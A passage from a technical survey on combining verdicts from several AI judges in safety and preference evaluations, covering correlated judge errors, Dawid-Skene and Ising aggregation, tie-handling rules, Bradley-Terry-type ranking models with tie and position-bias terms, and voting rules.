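The figures in the last row come from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others. Kohli let the error rates vary with how much people disagreed about an item, since all judges might struggle with ambiguous items. That adjustment explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Some of the rest may come from item difficulty, because an item that is clear to people can mislead language models.

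Unanimous labels were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

Using models from different companies didn't make the judges independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, and a panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the full panel's effective votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94.

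Newer models seem to be no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together were worth 1.4 independent votes on RewardBench, and about the same on a set of safety comparisons. Ten judges built from five small open models, each with two kinds of instructions, were worth about 3.5. But panels worth more independent votes weren't always more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 large and small models was worth 3.8 votes, and its majority verdict was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three large models.

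Shared errors can also make a difference between two methods look statistically significant when it isn't. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes, but the ten votes on one pair are not ten independent observations. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a z of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, while counting each pair once gave 1.52. On one type of question, 28% of resampled comparisons were significant only when the votes were counted separately, although on mathematics and precise instruction-following the share was at most 2%. An evaluator can avoid the problem by averaging the judges' votes on each prompt and basing the test on the number of prompts.

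### Dawid-Skene: estimating error rates without known answers

Giving better judges more weight normally requires human labels to find out which judges are better. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way around this in 1979. For harmful-or-safe verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Guess a label for every answer from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the share of answers that are harmful.
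3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting an answer with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a harmful answer and 0.3 of a safe one, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 starts with the odds that any answer is harmful and multiplies them by one factor per judge:

factor for a "harmful" vote = sensitivity ÷ (1 - specificity)

factor for a "safe" vote = (1 - sensitivity) ÷ specificity

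Suppose half the answers are harmful. Judge A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, while judges B and C have 0.6 for both. If A votes "harmful" and the others vote "safe", the odds that the answer is harmful are 1 × 9 × 0.67 × 0.67, or 4 to 1. That is a probability of 80%, even though two of the three judges voted "safe".

It may seem impossible to learn that A is better without knowing any answers, but the information is in how often the judges agree. If errors are independent and each judge is equally accurate on harmful and safe answers, then for any two judges

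2 × agreement rate - 1 = (2 × first accuracy - 1) × (2 × second accuracy - 1)

In the example, A agrees with each of B and C on 58% of answers, while B and C agree on 52%. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2 × A's accuracy - 1)² = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B and C. With enough answers, the four steps should converge to these values.

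Now suppose B and C share most of their errors and agree on 90% of answers, although each is still only 60% accurate. The equations now give B and C an accuracy of 95% and A an accuracy of 59%. When B and C outvote A, Dawid-Skene assigns their verdict a 99.6% probability of being right, but it is right only 15% of the time. More answers wouldn't expose the mistake, because a panel where B and C really were 95% accurate and A was 59% accurate would produce the same pattern of votes. The evaluator would need some human labels, or more judges that don't share B and C's errors.

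This weakness probably explains why Dawid-Skene did worse than a simple majority on MNLI in Kohli's study. Dawid-Skene can still help when the judges differ widely in quality. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined ratings from one leading proprietary model and four open models and compared the resulting rankings with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the rank correlation was 0.555 with Dawid-Skene and 0.521 with a plain average. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared when Ahn used only 50 summaries at a time (0.529 and 0.526). On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene estimates 25 error rates for each judge, so with five judges and 50 items it has only 250 ratings from which to estimate 125 error rates.

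### Modeling the dependence between judges

An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, adds terms for pairs of judges. For a given true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to e raised to this score:

score = sum of h for each judge that votes "harmful" + sum of W for each pair of judges that both vote "harmful"

Here h is a judge's own tendency to vote "harmful". A positive W for a pair of judges means that they vote "harmful" together more often than their separate tendencies would predict. If every W is zero, the judges are independent and the model reduces to Dawid-Skene's.

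*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If the values of W are the same for harmful and safe answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for redundant judges. If the values differ, how closely the judges agree is also evidence of whether an answer is harmful. For example, judges might agree closely about harmful answers and scatter on safe ones. The size of the majority would then help identify harmful answers in a way that the judges' individual error rates can't.

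They also give an example in which assuming independence reverses the verdict. Judges 1 and 3 nearly always vote alike, but on one answer judge 1 votes "safe" and judges 2 and 3 vote "harmful". Multiplying the judges' individual rates, which are themselves correct, gives a 96.8% probability that the answer is harmful. But this combination of votes occurs on 0.48% of safe answers and only 0.02% of harmful ones, so the true probability is 3.8%. The example is artificial, because judges 1 and 3 vote for the wrong label more often than not, and the combination occurs on about one answer in 400.

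On real data the gains were larger than Kohli's results would suggest. Six judges classified text passages as relevant or not, comments as toxic or not, and summaries as correct or not:

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same W for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, separate W for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

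The comparison doesn't include the best single judge, which was the method to beat in Kohli's study. The model also needs a lot of data. Six judges form 15 pairs, so using separate terms for each label means estimating 30 values of W. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items to do this.

Other corrections for correlated errors have been less dependable. Kohli gave correlated judges less weight, using human labels to estimate the correlations. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Hossain and colleagues tested two ways of discounting agreement between judges with shared errors, and neither consistently beat a simple majority vote.

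### A preregistered test of swapping judges

Researchers without human labels sometimes check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026). They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. Five judges compared pairs of answers from nine AI systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. In each conversation, a user had already voted for one of the two answers. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers applied the tie rule.

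They first ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. They then looked at the 23 pairs of systems with a statistically significant winner in the human votes. The last two columns show how many of those pairs also had a significant winner in the judge's verdicts, and how many of these winners matched the human one.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Winners found, of 23 | Winners matching |
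|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means the two rankings disagree on two pairs, and a tau of 0.17 means they disagree on 15. The researchers had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The majority of all five judges did worse than either Flash-Lite or Haiku alone.

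To test whether judges from different companies agree, Han and Kim used the three cheaper judges: Flash-Lite, Haiku and Luna. Precision is the share of a judge's significant winners that match the human votes, and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs for which the judge finds a winner. Average precision was 0.80 for single judges and 0.90 when two judges had to find the same winner.

All of this gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna alone was right on 7 of its 14 winners, and on 7 of the 8 that another judge confirmed. But 8 winners out of 23 is only 35% coverage. Flash-Lite and Haiku gained nothing from confirming each other, because they picked the same 23 winners, including the same mistake. An evaluator who started with Haiku and required Luna's agreement would have gone from 22 correct winners out of 23 to 7 out of 8, losing most of the results and some precision. Luna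 may have done poorly partly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

The study also found that the three cheaper judges often disagreed with the human voter on the same conversations. When none of them called a tie, all three went against the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Han and Kim caution that this doesn't prove a shared bias, because each conversation has only one human vote. If three judges always picked the better answer and voters picked the worse one 15% of the time, all three judges would disagree with the voter on 15% of conversations, although independence would predict 0.3%. Several votes per conversation would help separate shared bias from voter error. Voter noise probably accounts for much of the overlap, because the judges shared only one wrong winner among the 23 pairs, where individual voters' quirks largely average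 out.

After seeing the results from the three Claude models, the researchers dropped a planned sixth judge, for what they describe as logistical reasons, and changed how the five-judge majority vote handles ties. They did not use the majority vote to test their hypotheses, but dropping the sixth judge could have affected the precision result, which depends heavily on Luna.

### Rules for a split panel

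Under Han and Kim's revised majority rule, judges that return a tie or no usable verdict abstain, and only votes for A or B count. This gives more weight to judges that rarely call ties. If one judge picks A and four call a tie, A wins outright, whereas averaging the five verdicts would give A a score of 0.6. In this study, a tie usually meant that the judge's verdict had changed with the order of the answers, so the more consistent judges had more influence. Luna abstained on about 22% of conversations and Opus on about 12%.

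A fixed-priority rule names one judge in advance to settle ties. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used three judges and gave priority to the largest model. Three usable harmful-or-safe votes always produce a majority, so the priority matters only when one judge's output is unusable and the other two disagree. The rule leaves no answer undecided, but the closest cases reflect the biases of the largest judge, which is not necessarily the best one.

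Defaulting to safe applies the unanimous-harmful rule to different judges instead of repeated calls, and defaulting to harmful does the same with the any-harmful rule. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports how two judges labeled the same 2,376 answers. Both called 147 unsafe, the first judge alone called another 5 unsafe, and the second alone called another 266 unsafe. Different rules turn these counts into very different rates:

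| Rule | Answers counted as unsafe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default to safe | 147 of 2,376 | 6.2% |
| First judge has priority | 152 of 2,376 | 6.4% |
| Discard splits | 147 of 2,105 | 7.0% |
| Average the two verdicts | 282.5 of 2,376 | 11.9% |
| Second judge has priority | 413 of 2,376 | 17.4% |
| Default to harmful | 418 of 2,376 | 17.6% |

The second judge was much stricter than the first, so it also called unsafe nearly everything the first did. When the two disagree, defaulting to safe therefore gives almost the same result as using the first judge alone, and defaulting to harmful gives almost the same result as using the second. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge's rate of unsafe answers is closer to the truth. The choice of judge may affect comparisons less than it affects rates. In the same study, switching judges changed the gap in unsafe answers between two types of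 prompt only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

Counting an answer as safe whenever the judges disagree favors methods whose answers can satisfy the most lenient judge. Han and Takahashi rejected this rule because it more than tripled the apparent benefit of their safety patch on small models. Counting disagreements as harmful favors methods that avoid anything a severe judge might flag, including harmless discussion of dangerous subjects.

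*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) shows a drawback of cautious judging. Its developers tuned a panel to miss few harmful answers, but the panel still missed 16.4% of them and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, a model that gave harmful answers 10% of the time would get a measured rate of 42%, and one that did so 20% of the time would get 47%. The models would be ranked correctly, but the second would appear only slightly worse despite giving harmful answers twice as often. The developers warn in the documentation against treating the rates as precise, and they grade each model against a fixed reference instead.

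When judges return scores, the evaluator can take the mean or the median. The mean uses every score, so one extreme score can move the result. If three judges give an answer 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 for safety, the mean is 0.5 and the median is 0.6. The median reduces the influence of a single outlying judge, whether that judge is wrong or is the only one to detect a real danger. In Ahn's tests with five judges, the median matched human rankings about as well as the mean on summaries and less well on dialogue and translations. Dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest matched them slightly better than either on all three.

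*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal advice, uses the median of three judges' scores. If one judge was made by the same company as the model under test, the benchmark excludes that judge and takes the mean of the other two, which removes the protection against an outlier. With the scores above, the answer gets 0.6 from the full panel, 0.4 without the judge that gave 0.7, and 0.65 without the judge that gave 0.2. Two companies' models could therefore get different scores for identical answers.

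## Statistical ranking models with terms for ties and answer order

A win rate summarizes how one method did against one opponent. Evaluators who compare many methods have to combine the results, and some pairs may have been compared on more prompts than others. A statistical ranking model gives each method a strength and finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts together. Extra terms can represent ties and position bias.

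### The Bradley-Terry model

One of the most widely used models of this kind is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. If methods i and j have strengths s_i and s_j, the chance that i wins is

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^-(s_i - s_j))

Two methods of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A strength gap of 1 raises the stronger method's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the gaps matter, so an evaluator can set one method's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. Because each method has a single strength, the model can't represent a preference cycle.

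The best-fitting strengths are those that make the observed verdicts most probable. With them, each method's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For two methods the answer is simple: the gap is ln(wins ÷ losses). For more than two, a computer starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, writes π_i for e^s_i and w_ij for the number of times i beat j, and updates each method in turn:

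new π_i = (sum over j of w_ij × π_j ÷ (π_i + π_j)) ÷ (sum over j of w_ji ÷ (π_i + π_j))

Newman proved that this procedure reaches the same answer as Zermelo's original one. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it needed an average of 12 iterations, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's.

A method that never loses gets an infinite strength. This could easily happen when a well-trained model is compared with an untrained one. Newman fixes this by adding two fictitious games for each method against an average opponent, one won and one lost.

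### Three ways to enter a tie

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, so evaluators have to deal with them before fitting it. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, lists three standard treatments: counting a tie as a full win for each side, counting it as half a win for each side, or dropping it.

Take the two methods from the earlier example, each compared with the same original model on 100 prompts. Method A had 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 flips, and method B had 62 wins, 30 losses and 8 flips. With flips recorded as ties and the original model's strength set to zero, the strengths are:

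| Treatment of ties | A's strength | B's strength | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full win each | ln(90 ÷ 70) = 0.25 | ln(70 ÷ 38) = 0.61 | B |
| Half a win each | ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.41 | ln(66 ÷ 34) = 0.66 | B |
| Dropped | ln(30 ÷ 10) = 1.10 | ln(62 ÷ 30) = 0.73 | A |

Counting each tie as half a win ranks the methods as the half-tie win rate did, and dropping ties ranks them as the discard win rate did. Giving each side a full win for a tie divides a method's net lead by 1 plus its flip rate, while dropping ties divides it by 1 minus its flip rate. Methods with many flips therefore lose ground when ties count as full wins and gain ground when ties are dropped.

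### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Two older extensions give ties their own probability. In 1967 Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't see a difference smaller than some threshold η, and calls a tie whenever the difference on a particular comparison falls below it. This is the same idea as the range around zero in the earlier margin model. With ν = e^η, the chances are

P(i wins) = π_i ÷ (π_i + ν × π_j)

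P(j wins) = π_j ÷ (π_j + ν × π_i)

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. Here ν is at least 1, and at exactly 1 there are no ties.

Davidson started in 1970 from a different assumption, that allowing ties should leave the ratio of wins to losses unchanged. A tie competes with the two wins as a third option, with a weight that depends on both strengths:

P(i wins) = π_i ÷ (π_i + π_j + ν × √(π_i × π_j))

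P(tie) = ν × √(π_i × π_j) ÷ (π_i + π_j + ν × √(π_i × π_j))

In this model ν can be any positive number. Newman writes the same term as 2ν, so fitted values of ν differ by a factor of two between the two versions. When a comparison doesn't end in a tie, Davidson's model gives the same win probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model. In both extensions, ties are most likely between equally strong methods.

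Fitting them to the same counts, with one ν for both methods, gives:

| Model | A's strength | B's strength | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0.40 | 0.94 | B |
| Davidson | 0.63 | 1.04 | B |

Compared with dropping ties, Davidson's model lowers A's estimated strength from 1.10 to 0.63, because 60 ties suggest that A is close to the original model. It raises B's from 0.73 to 1.04, because 8 ties suggest a wide gap. Its ranking matches the half-tie ranking because both fits make each method's expected score (wins plus half its ties) equal to its actual score. So if every method faces the same opponents on the same number of prompts, the method with the higher score gets the higher strength under either model.

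Davidson's model fits the ties themselves very poorly. It predicts 35% ties for A and 33% for B, but the real figures are 60% and 8%. An evaluator could fix this by giving each method its own ν, but the strengths would then return to 1.10 and 0.73 and A would rank first, exactly as if the evaluator had dropped the ties. This happens because a completely free tie term absorbs all the information about strength in the ties. Giving each method its own tie term in the Rao-Kupper model leaves the two methods practically level, with A at 0.675 and B at 0.668. Both versions reproduce the counts perfectly but disagree about whether A has a clear lead, so an evaluator can't choose between them by how well they fit.

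### How the models compare on real data

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, fitted four models to Chatbot Arena votes and tested their predictions on votes left out of the fit. Davidson's model and Bradley-Terry with half-ties performed almost identically, and Rao-Kupper performed worst of the four. To compare the models fairly, the researchers split each predicted chance of a tie equally between the two sides. The test therefore measured how well a model predicted the average score, and a model could do well even if its predicted tie rates were badly wrong.

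*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examines ties in 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots. About a fifth of the votes were ties. With a single tie parameter, both the Rao-Kupper and the Davidson model had errors of more than 10% on ties. Using a different parameter for each pair of chatbots, calculated from a limited set of numbers for each chatbot, cut those errors by a factor of about 100.

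The better fit did not change the rankings much. Ameli and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from 30 versions of the models and found them highly correlated. The chatbots at the top kept their places, while those lower down moved more. Letting the amount of random variation differ from one pair of chatbots to another changed the rankings most, and adding tie terms had less effect.

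When Wainer compared machine-learning algorithms across many data sets, the three simple ways of handling ties performed about equally well, but Davidson's model was far worse. With ten algorithms and 50 data sets, intervals meant to contain 90% of the observed counts contained 99% when ties were split and only 58% under Davidson's model. Wainer found this surprising because Davidson designed the model for ties.

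Part of the gap probably comes from the test, in which Davidson's model has to predict how many ties occur as well as who wins, while the simple treatments take the converted counts as given. The data may also be unusually hard for a single tie parameter, because Wainer counted small differences as ties and two similar algorithms will tie far more often than two unrelated ones, as with A's 60 ties and B's 8. If so, the studies agree more than they seem to, because one tie parameter describes ties badly but can still predict scores and rankings about as well as half-ties do. For a ranking alone, there is little reason to prefer Davidson's model to the simpler half-tie fit when all methods answer the same prompts.

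### Adding a term for answer order

Position bias can enter the model as one more number, b, for each judge:

log-odds that i beats j, with i shown first = s_i - s_j + b

log-odds that i beats j, with i shown second = s_i - s_j - b

As in the earlier margin model, b is positive when the judge favors the first answer. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to 21 AI judges on three sets of human-labeled comparisons, with every pair shown in both orders. The values of b differed widely between judges in both size and sign, so a panel needs a separate b for each judge.

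When a judge has seen a pair in both orders, b is easy to recover. Adding the two log-odds cancels b and leaves twice the gap in strength, and subtracting them cancels the strengths and leaves 2b. The averaging rule also uses both orders, but it averages the win rates instead of the log-odds, and the results differ. Suppose i is stronger than j by 0.5:

| b | i's win rate when first | i's win rate when second | Average of the two | Win rate with b removed |
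|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 18.2% | 55.3% | 62.2% |

Cai and colleagues proved that averaging never changes which of the two methods is ahead. However, it moves the win rate toward 50%, and a more biased judge moves it closer. Two papers that use different judges can therefore report different leads for the same pair of methods, even if both judges prefer the better method equally strongly.

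Averaged win rates also no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A is stronger than B by 1, B is stronger than C by 1, and the order term b is 2. The averaged win rates correspond to gaps of 0.45 for A over B and for B over C, but the gap for A over C is 1.05 instead of their sum, 0.90. Cai and colleagues point out that the error need not be large in practice, because when b is small, averaging mostly shrinks all the gaps by a similar factor. The order term is a refinement if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

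An order term matters much more when the orders are unbalanced. Cai and colleagues took five judges that were especially sensitive to order, kept all the verdicts from one order and discarded 95% of those from the other. A Bradley-Terry fit that ignored order and pooled the judges became much worse at predicting human votes, while the fits with an order term stayed stable. Those fits also stayed stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. Judging a small share of the pairs in both orders may therefore be enough to correct the ranking, with far fewer verdicts than judging every pair twice.

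A single b per judge is a simplification, since a judge's bias could be stronger for some pairs of methods than others. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues let the bias vary between pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1. Kendall's tau with the true ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for their main method, which combines judges' verdicts with some human labels. Their model also leaves out ties. They reached the same broad conclusions whether they dropped ties or counted them as half-wins. But if a judge calls more ties in one order than in the other, neither treatment would capture that.

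The order model also predicts what happens when an evaluator turns flips into ties. Let D be the gap in strength, and suppose the judge's two verdicts on a pair are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives these relative chances:

win in both orders : flip : loss in both orders = e^2D : (e^b + e^-b) × e^D : 1

This is exactly Davidson's model, with the gap doubled and ν equal to e^b + e^-b, so Davidson's tie term suits flips more naturally than Rao-Kupper's does. But e^b + e^-b is never less than 2, which would make equally strong methods flip on at least half of all pairs. Many judges flip far less often, and the fitted ν in the example was only 1.13. The mismatch probably comes from the independence assumption. A judge may strongly prefer A's answer on one prompt and B's on the next, so its two verdicts on the same prompt agree more often than the methods' overall strengths would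 suggest. An evaluator therefore can't infer a judge's position bias from a fitted ν.

### What comparisons can't identify

If a new method always appears first and the baseline always second, the log-odds are s_new - s_baseline + b. Raising b by 0.3 and lowering the new method's strength by 0.3 leaves the log-odds unchanged, so no number of verdicts can separate b from the method's strength. Statisticians call b "not identified" in this case. If ten new methods all appear first against the same baseline, b adds the same amount to each, so their order is reliable but their lead over the baseline is not. But if A always appears first and B always second, A gains b and B loses b, which can reverse their ranking.

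Cai and colleagues show that, when comparisons link all the methods, b is identified if and only if the order terms around some loop of comparisons don't cancel. Showing one pair in both orders creates the shortest such loop. A loop of three methods also works, even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose the log-odds for the first answer are 0.9 when A comes first against B, 0.6 when B comes first against C, and 0 when C comes first against A. The strengths cancel when these are added, so 3b = 1.5 and b = 0.5. A is then stronger than B by 0.4, and B is stronger than C by 0.1.

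Other biases are harder to remove, because an evaluator can swap the order of two answers but can't swap their length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied a model that adds a bonus c for a fixed feature x of each answer, such as elaborate wording. They proved that the verdicts stay equally probable if the evaluator changes every quality score and the bonus together:

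new quality = quality + δ × x

new c = c - δ

for any number δ. Suppose method A always writes long answers, method B always writes short ones, and the judge prefers A by 1.0. A could be better by 1.0 with no length bias, better by 0.2 with a length bonus of 0.8, or worse by 0.5 with a bonus of 1.5. More comparisons don't help. Xu and colleagues tested 48 real sets of judge verdicts and found no information at all about c, even after multiplying the number of comparisons by 26.

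Software can still produce an estimate of c, because a Bayesian fit adds starting assumptions about which values are likely. In effect, the usual assumptions treat quality and length as unrelated, so the fit attributes any correlation between them to bias. When Xu and colleagues built test answers in which quality and length were unrelated, the correction worked well. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the share of the five best answers that the ranking found rose from 50% to 82%. The correction did nothing for the strongest judges, which showed little of this bias, and it made rankings worse on two public datasets. In their tests, it began to make rankings worse once the correlation between quality and the feature being corrected for passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

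In *Polyrating*, Dekoninck and colleagues found that being in the favored position gave an answer an advantage of about 38 rating points with AI judges and 3 with human voters. For scale, 50 points separated the first and tenth chatbots in the Arena. They estimated the advantage from length at 48 points with AI judges and 41 with people. The position estimate measures bias because the order of the answers has nothing to do with their quality. The length effect can be estimated because the model gives each chatbot a single strength while its answers vary in length, but the effect is bias only if a chatbot's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

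Safety training often changes the style of all answers, for example by adding a warning to each one. If a judge favors answers with warnings, an evaluator can't tell from its verdicts whether the method made answers safer or only made them look safer. Xu and colleagues suggest two remedies. The evaluator can use a small set of trusted labels to check whether the correction improves the ranking, or present the same content in two versions, such as with and without elaborate wording, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the wording. The second approach is awkward for warnings, because a warning may be part of what makes an answer safe.

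### Does a tie mean that two methods are equal?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a tie mostly reflects the prompt, whereas half-ties and both tie models treat it as evidence that two methods are close in strength. They used about 160,000 votes from three public arenas where users compared text chatbots, search tools and models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. They replayed the votes in order with four rating systems, each of which predicts the next result and then updates its ratings. Normally a tie moves the two ratings closer together. Skipping those updates made the predictions more accurate, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect.

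These gains are small. For example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Stronger evidence comes from which prompts produce draws. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the ratings of the two models being compared hardly mattered, and draws were slightly rarer than usual only for the widest tenth of gaps.

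That last result conflicts with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. It also conflicts with Lee's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, in which ties were almost twice as common for closely matched pairs as for typical ones. Lee measured closeness by the pair's own win rate and left out pairs with few votes, while Tang and colleagues used ratings that changed as the votes came in. Noise in those ratings could hide a real connection between closeness and ties, but I doubt anyone can settle this from the published figures.

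The argument applies only partly to flips. An easy prompt should produce flips for the same reason that it produces draws. If both methods refuse a request for bomb-making instructions in almost the same words, the judge has no basis for preferring either answer, so its verdict depends on its position bias. Flips do seem to be more common when answers are closely matched, since judges in the SAGE tests were much less consistent when one model had written all the answers. But flips also depend on the judge, because a larger b turns more pairs into flips, whereas an arena user sees the pair once and declares the draw.

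Easy prompts can greatly change the size of a half-tie lead. Suppose A beats B on 50 difficult prompts and loses on 30, and the verdict flips on another 20. The half-tie strength gap is then 0.41. Adding 300 easy prompts that both methods refuse, where the verdict always flips, shrinks the gap to 0.10. Dropping flips gives a gap of 0.51 with or without the easy prompts. The 0.10 gap fairly reflects how rarely the methods differ on the larger set, but it is a poor guide to how they compare when they do differ.

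In an arena, different pairs of models get different prompts, so a pair that happens to draw easy ones will look closer than it is. Safety evaluators usually give every method the same prompts. If 300 easy prompts produce a flip for every method, they shrink all the half-tie leads over the baseline by the same factor and don't change the ranking. But if method A has flips on 60 of 100 prompts and method B has flips on 8 of the same 100, the prompts can't fully explain the difference. A may have changed the original model's answers less, and dropping its flips would discard that evidence.

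An evaluator can check this by counting, for each prompt, how many methods had a flip. If the same prompts flip for nearly every method, the flips mostly reflect the prompts, and half-ties and dropped ties will usually give the same order. If the flips are concentrated in one or two methods, half-ties are the safer default, and the evaluator should read some of the flipped answers to see whether they are alike.

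## Voting rules and preference cycles

The Bradley-Terry model and its extensions assume that each method has a single strength, but voting rules don't need to. These rules treat each test prompt as a voter and the judge's verdicts on that prompt as its ballot. A flip can then be counted as either indifference between the two methods or an abstention on that pair.

### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

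Suppose a judge compares methods A, B and C on five prompts, sees every pair in both orders, and prefers these methods:

| Prompt | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B |
| 2 | A | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | C |
| 4 | B | A | B |
| 5 | flip | A | B |

A leads B by 3 to 1 with one flip, A leads C by 4 to 1, and B leads C by 3 to 2.

Borda's rule gives a method one point for each rival it beats on each prompt. If a flip gives each side half a point, A scores 7.5, B scores 4.5 and C scores 3.

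Copeland's rule depends only on which method leads each pairing. A method's score is the number of methods it leads minus the number it trails, so A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores -2.

Kemeny's rule counts the verdicts that contradict each possible ranking and picks the ranking with the fewest. Four of the 14 clear verdicts contradict the ranking A, B, C: one for B over A, one for C over A and two for C over B. Five contradict A, C, B, and each of the other four rankings does worse, so the rule picks A, B, C. The search grows quickly, from six rankings of three methods to about 3.6 million rankings of ten.

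### When a third option changes the order

All three rules put A first. It beats each rival on more prompts than it loses, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules always rank a Condorcet winner first, but Borda's rule sometimes does not.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red wins under the Borda count, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2.

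Borda's choice of red may be reasonable. If the colors were safety training methods and the people were prompts, blue would be the safest method on three prompts and the least safe on two, while red would never be the least safe. An evaluator who worries most about bad failures might prefer red.

The stronger objection is that red's lead depends on green. Without green, blue would have won by 3 to 2. Adding green reversed the order of red and blue, even though no one changed their mind about those two. A rule that never allows this satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Borda's rule doesn't satisfy it, and neither does a Bradley-Terry fit with half-ties, because it ranks methods exactly as Borda's rule does when every pair is compared on the same number of prompts.

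Kenneth Arrow proved that switching to another voting rule can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a rule can turn any set of ballots on three or more options into a ranking, follows the voters whenever they are unanimous, and doesn't just copy one voter's ballot. Then for some ballots, the order of two options must depend on how voters rank a third.

Kemeny's rule can also reverse the order of two methods when a third is added. With only methods A and B, it ranks A first if A leads by one prompt. If a third method, C, leads A by three prompts and trails B by three, the best ranking becomes B, C, A, because it contradicts only A's one-prompt lead over B. Adding a variant to a paper's results table can therefore reverse two other methods without any new verdict on that pair.

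### Why margins treat ties and abstentions alike

With w wins, l losses and f flips between two methods, the margin is wins minus losses. Counting each flip as a tie gives both sides half a point, which cancels:

(w + f/2) - (l + f/2) = w - l

If each flip counts as an abstention, neither side gains a vote, so the margin is again w - l. Any rule that uses only the margins therefore gives the same ranking either way.

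Copeland's rule clearly qualifies, because it needs only the sign of each margin. For Kemeny's rule, consider a pair that a ranking puts in a certain order, and let m be the margin of the higher method over the lower. The number of verdicts against that order is

l = ((w + l) - m) ÷ 2

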